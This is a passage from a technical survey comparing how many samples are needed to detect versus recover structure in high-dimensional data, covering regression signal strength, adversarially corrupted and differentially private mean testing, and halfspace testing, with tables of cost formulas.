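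Longer chains allow more accurate combinations, but their averages are noisier. A chain of i samples requires about d^(1−1/i) samples in total, which is √d for pairs, d^(2/3) for chains of three and d^(3/4) for chains of four. To estimate the unexplained variance to within η, chains of length about log(1/η) are enough if Σ is well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest variances differ by at most a constant factor. If some directions may have almost no variance, the chains need a length of about 1/√η. The sample sizes are therefore about

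d^(1−1/log(1/η)) for a well-conditioned covariance

d^(1−√η) for any covariance with bounded variances

The table gives these powers of d for d = 10,000. It leaves out factors that depend only on η. These factors can be large, so the table shows only how the requirements scale.

| Accuracy η | Covariance known | Unknown, well conditioned | Unknown, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 180 | 540 |
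| 0.01 | 100 | 1,350 | 3,980 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 2,640 | 7,470 |

For any fixed accuracy, the exponent stays below 1, so estimating the signal's strength still takes fewer samples than recovering the signal in high dimensions. Kong and Valiant call this surprising, because fewer than order d samples are not enough to estimate either w or Σ, and Verzelen and Gassiat had conjectured that it was impossible. Kong and Valiant also prove that neither exponent can be improved, even for Gaussian inputs. For the medical team with 20,000 genes, the same formulas give about 270 or 870 patients at η = 0.1, and 2,300 or 7,400 at η = 0.01, compared with √d = 141.

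Both rates also require a bound on the largest input variance times the squared length of b. Kong and Valiant prove that without this bound, it takes at least order d samples even to distinguish labels that are an exact linear function of the inputs from labels that are pure noise. A strong signal can lie in a direction where the inputs barely vary. If the variance in that direction is 0.000001 and b has length 1,000, the signal contributes 1 to the label variance, but the pairwise average is only 0.000001.

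With enough unlabeled data to estimate the covariance, the test again needs only on the order of √d labels. If the inputs have light tails, about d/η² unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate the covariance to within a relative error of η. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, that is on the order of a million inputs. Sparsity also helps. Verzelen and Gassiat show that if k is below √d by some power of d, the square-root lasso, a version of the lasso that doesn't require the noise level, estimates the signal's share at the best possible rate even when the covariance and k are unknown.

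### How an adversary hides a shift

Suppose the null model is still pure noise, but under the planted model an adversary who knows w replaces each sample with probability γ. The norm test uses the average of the samples, so the adversary's best strategy is to bring that average back to zero.

In the running example, let γ be 1/4. Three quarters of the samples come from N(w, I), and the adversary draws the rest from N(−3w, I). The mean is then ¾w − ¼·3w = 0. With 500 samples, ‖Z‖² averages 10,003 instead of 10,500, hardly different from the 10,000 of pure noise. The corrupted samples don't look like outliers either, because their squared lengths exceed those of pure noise by only about 9 on average, while the standard deviation is 141.

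The second-moment method shows that no other test does much better. Like random signs, the attack removes the first-order term in the overlap ⟨u, v⟩. With 500 samples, the second moment is about 1.35, so the error probabilities of any test sum to at least 0.70. On clean data, the norm test's error probabilities sum to 0.09.

The adversary must add variance along w, 3 units in this example and roughly ε²/γ in general. In the spiked covariance model, extra variance β becomes detectable at about d/β² samples, so detecting this attack takes on the order of dγ²/ε⁴ samples.

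Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2017 that testing takes order d samples for fixed ε if γ = ε/100. If γ is as small as ε/d^(c/4), for a constant c between 0 and 1, testing still takes at least order d^(1−c) samples. Corruption affects recovery much less, since order d/ε² samples are enough to estimate the mean to within an error of order ε with or without it. The simplest such estimator, the Tukey median, is slow to compute in high dimensions. When γ is a fixed fraction of ε, the gap between detection and recovery therefore disappears, up to a constant factor.

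*The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* (2020) finds the same pattern for covariance matrices. Learning a d × d covariance matrix to within a fixed overall error across its entries takes order d² samples, with or without corruption. Corruption raises the number of samples needed for testing from order d to roughly order d².

### An adversary who sees the data

An adversary who can look at the clean samples first is more dangerous. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that such an adversary can make the norm test fail with a single sample, even one of ordinary length. In the running example with 500 samples, the other 499 add up to a vector of length about 2,290 when there is a signal. A sample of length 100 pointing directly opposite this vector lowers the sum of inner products by about 229,000, which is more than enough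 to cancel the signal's contribution of about 125,000. Under pure noise, a sample pointing in the same direction as the sum of the others would cause a false alarm.

A test can easily catch this particular attack. For an honest sample, the inner products with all the others add up to only about √(nd), or 2,200, so the statistician can discard any sample far above that. But the adversary can spread the attack over γn samples that each stay near this limit and together shift the sum by about γn√(nd). The signal contributes about n²ε²/2, so it outweighs the attack once n is above the order of

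dγ²/ε⁴

Up to logarithmic factors, detection against this adversary needs the larger of √d/ε² and dγ²/ε⁴ samples. Canonne and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this bound in quadratic time. If γ is below about ε/d^(1/4), corruption doesn't change the order of the sample size. Above that threshold, recovery needs about (ε/γ)² times as many samples as detection, a ratio that no longer grows with the dimension.

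An adversary who must choose the corrupted samples in advance is weaker. For d = 100 million, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the formulas give these orders of magnitude, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Task | Samples |
|---|---|
| Detection, clean data | 1 million |
| Detection, adversary who cannot see the data | 4.6 million |
| Detection, adversary who sees the data | 100 million |
| Recovery | 10 billion |

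The second row assumes unlimited computing time. Low-degree polynomials need about 100 million samples against either adversary, which suggests that keeping the data secret doesn't help a fast test.

The corruption rate γ can itself be a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the data but isn't the target. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog study the simpler problem of choosing between two known distributions in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The best test for this problem limits how much any one sample can change the likelihood ratio. They construct pairs of distributions for which a tiny relative increase in γ multiplies the required sample size by a power of itself. If the statistician designs the test for a slightly smaller γ than the true one, the sum of its two error probabilities can tend to 1 as the data accumulate. But corruption rates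 below about the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions don't change the order of the sample size.

### Private tests

A statistician may also have to limit how much each sample can affect the result, to protect the privacy of the people in the data. A test is α-private if changing one person's record changes the probability of either result by a factor of at most e^α. The norm test fails this requirement because changing one record can reverse its result.

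Narayanan proves that private detection of a shift of length ε takes about as many samples as the largest of

√d/ε², d^(1/3)/(ε^(4/3)·α^(2/3)) and 1/(εα)

up to logarithmic factors. The known polynomial-time test needs the larger of √d/ε² and d^(1/4)/(εα).

We can get Narayanan's middle term from the formula for corrupted data. Changing m records changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(αm), so a private test automatically tolerates about 1/α corrupted samples, which is a share γ = 1/(αn) of the data. Substituting this share into n = dγ²/ε⁴ gives n³ = d/(α²ε⁴), whose cube root is the middle term. The last term comes from requiring that γ be smaller than ε.

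The table shows the largest term for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. Recovery takes on the order of 40,000 samples even without privacy.

| Privacy level α | Detection, any method | Detection, known fast method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 1,170 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,400 | 20,000 |

Privacy changes the order of the sample size only when α is below about ε/d^(1/4), which is 0.05 here. For any fixed α, √d/ε² is the largest term in high dimensions, so the gap between detection and recovery remains. Privacy does less damage than corruption because it protects against changes to a fixed number of records, which become a smaller share of the data as n grows, whereas an adversary can corrupt a fixed share however large n is.

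### Do the labels come from a halfspace?

A halfspace labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on, so y = sign(⟨w, x⟩ − t) for some vector w and threshold t. Before training a linear classifier, one might check whether any halfspace fits the data. The test should accept if some halfspace labels every input correctly, and reject if every halfspace mislabels more than a fraction τ of the inputs.

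If the inputs are standard Gaussian, √d samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to test whether the labels come from a halfspace. The test again uses the average of yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ over pairs. If the two labels are equally common, this average is 2/π, or about 0.64, for a halfspace and lower for any other labeling. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) notes that the same number of samples is enough for an unknown distribution if it is rotation-invariant. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) explains that learning the halfspace takes order d/τ samples if the method has to work for any distribution.

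These low-sample tests must sometimes reject a true halfspace. Every possible labeling of d + 1 points in general position matches some halfspace, so a test that never rejects a true halfspace needs at least d + 2 samples before it can reject anything.

If the inputs can have any distribution, testing takes as much data as learning. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, prove that it takes order d/τ samples, which improves the earlier lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Their main proof uses a "lock and key" construction that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found. Each input x has d random coordinates of ±1, followed by a short block of extra coordinates. The key is a secret vector a. The block encodes in binary the whole-number part of ⟨a, x⟩ plus the label, which is 1 or −1.

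Someone who knows the key can subtract ⟨a, x⟩ from the number in the block. Rounding changes the result by less than 1, so the difference has the same sign as the label. This calculation is linear in the coordinates, so a halfspace produces all the labels. In the other model, the number in the block contains a random sign unrelated to the label, and no halfspace fits the labels.

When the number of samples n is far smaller than d, no test can distinguish the two models. For almost any data from one model, another key would have produced the same data in the other model, because finding that key means solving n linear equations in d unknowns.

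### A test that may abstain

Most real data lie somewhere between an exact Gaussian and a distribution built to make the test fail. The statistician cannot check the assumption first, because no finite number of samples can confirm that a distribution is exactly Gaussian. Checking that d coordinates of ±1 are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples.

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, propose tests that can also return "abstain". If the inputs have the expected distribution, the test must give an answer. If they don't, it may abstain, but any answer it gives must be correct with high probability. The number of samples this takes depends on the property being tested. For example, a rule might label an input positive exactly when every condition on some list holds. Testing for such a rule from random samples alone takes order log d samples when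 the inputs are uniform, and a test that may abstain needs the same order. A test that must work for every distribution needs nearly order d.

For halfspaces, abstaining helps less. In a companion paper from November, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) prove that a test of this kind designed for standard Gaussian inputs needs at least order d^(2/3) random samples. For d = 10,000, d^(2/3) is about 464, while √d is 100. The lower bound holds even if the inputs are guaranteed to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance between 1 and 1 + θ in every direction, for a small constant θ.

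Their proof uses a small change in the inputs to hide a wrong label rule. Suppose the inputs have variance 1.1 instead of 1 along w, and variance 1 in every other direction. The extra variance would raise the pairwise average for the halfspace with direction w above 0.64. Adding noise to the labels near the boundary until about 10 percent of them disagree with the halfspace lowers the average back to 0.64, the value for a true halfspace with standard Gaussian inputs. The change in variance is also hard to detect, because the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance reveals it only at about d/0.1², or 1 million, samples.

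The total variation distance between the data from the two models is at most of order n^(3/2)/d, plus terms that vanish as d grows, so it stays small until n reaches about d^(2/3). Kong and Valiant's chains of three samples would reveal this particular trick at about the same sample size, because their average depends on the variance along w differently than the pairwise average does.

A test can do better if it can choose inputs and query their labels. With standard Gaussian inputs, the number of queries doesn't have to grow with d, while a test for arbitrary distributions needs nearly order d. Chen and colleagues give a test that may abstain and needs order d^(2/3). It estimates an input's distance from the boundary in two ways, from the input's projection on the average of y·x and from the share of nearby points with the same label, and the two estimates agree for a halfspace.

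The amount of data actually needed may be quite different from d^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra proposed several sharper bounds, which the paper lists as conjectures. One is that a test using only random samples needs order d of them even if it may abstain, which would be as many as learning needs. Another is that order log d queries are enough if the test can choose each one after seeing the earlier labels.

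### Costs compared

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except for log d in the sparse case. For regression with an unknown covariance, "detection" means estimating the unexplained variance to within η. The last three rows are for tests that use only random samples, with τ fixed.

| Problem | What is known about the null | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Everything, including the noise level | smaller of √d/ε² and 1/ε⁴ | d/ε² |
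| Regression | Input covariance, but not the noise level | √d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Regression | Covariance is well conditioned | d^(1−1/log(1/η)) | d |
| Regression | Covariance and coefficients are bounded | d^(1−√η) | d |
| Regression | No bounds on covariance or coefficients | d | at least d |
| Sparse regression, k well below √d | Everything, including the noise level | smaller of k·log d/ε² and 1/ε⁴ | k·log d/ε² |
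| Sparse regression, k well below √d | Input covariance, but not the noise level | k·log d/ε² | k·log d/ε² |
| Gaussian mean | Mean is zero and variances are at most 1 | √d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Gaussian mean, share γ corrupted | Clean samples are standard Gaussian | larger of √d/ε² and dγ²/ε⁴ | d/ε² |
| Gaussian mean, α-private test | Standard Gaussian | largest of √d/ε², d^(1/3)/(ε^(4/3)·α^(2/3)) and 1/(εα) | at least d/ε² |
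| Halfspace | Inputs are standard Gaussian | √d | d |
| Halfspace | Inputs are Gaussian with nearly equal variances | at least d^(2/3) | d |
| Halfspace | Nothing about the inputs | d | d |
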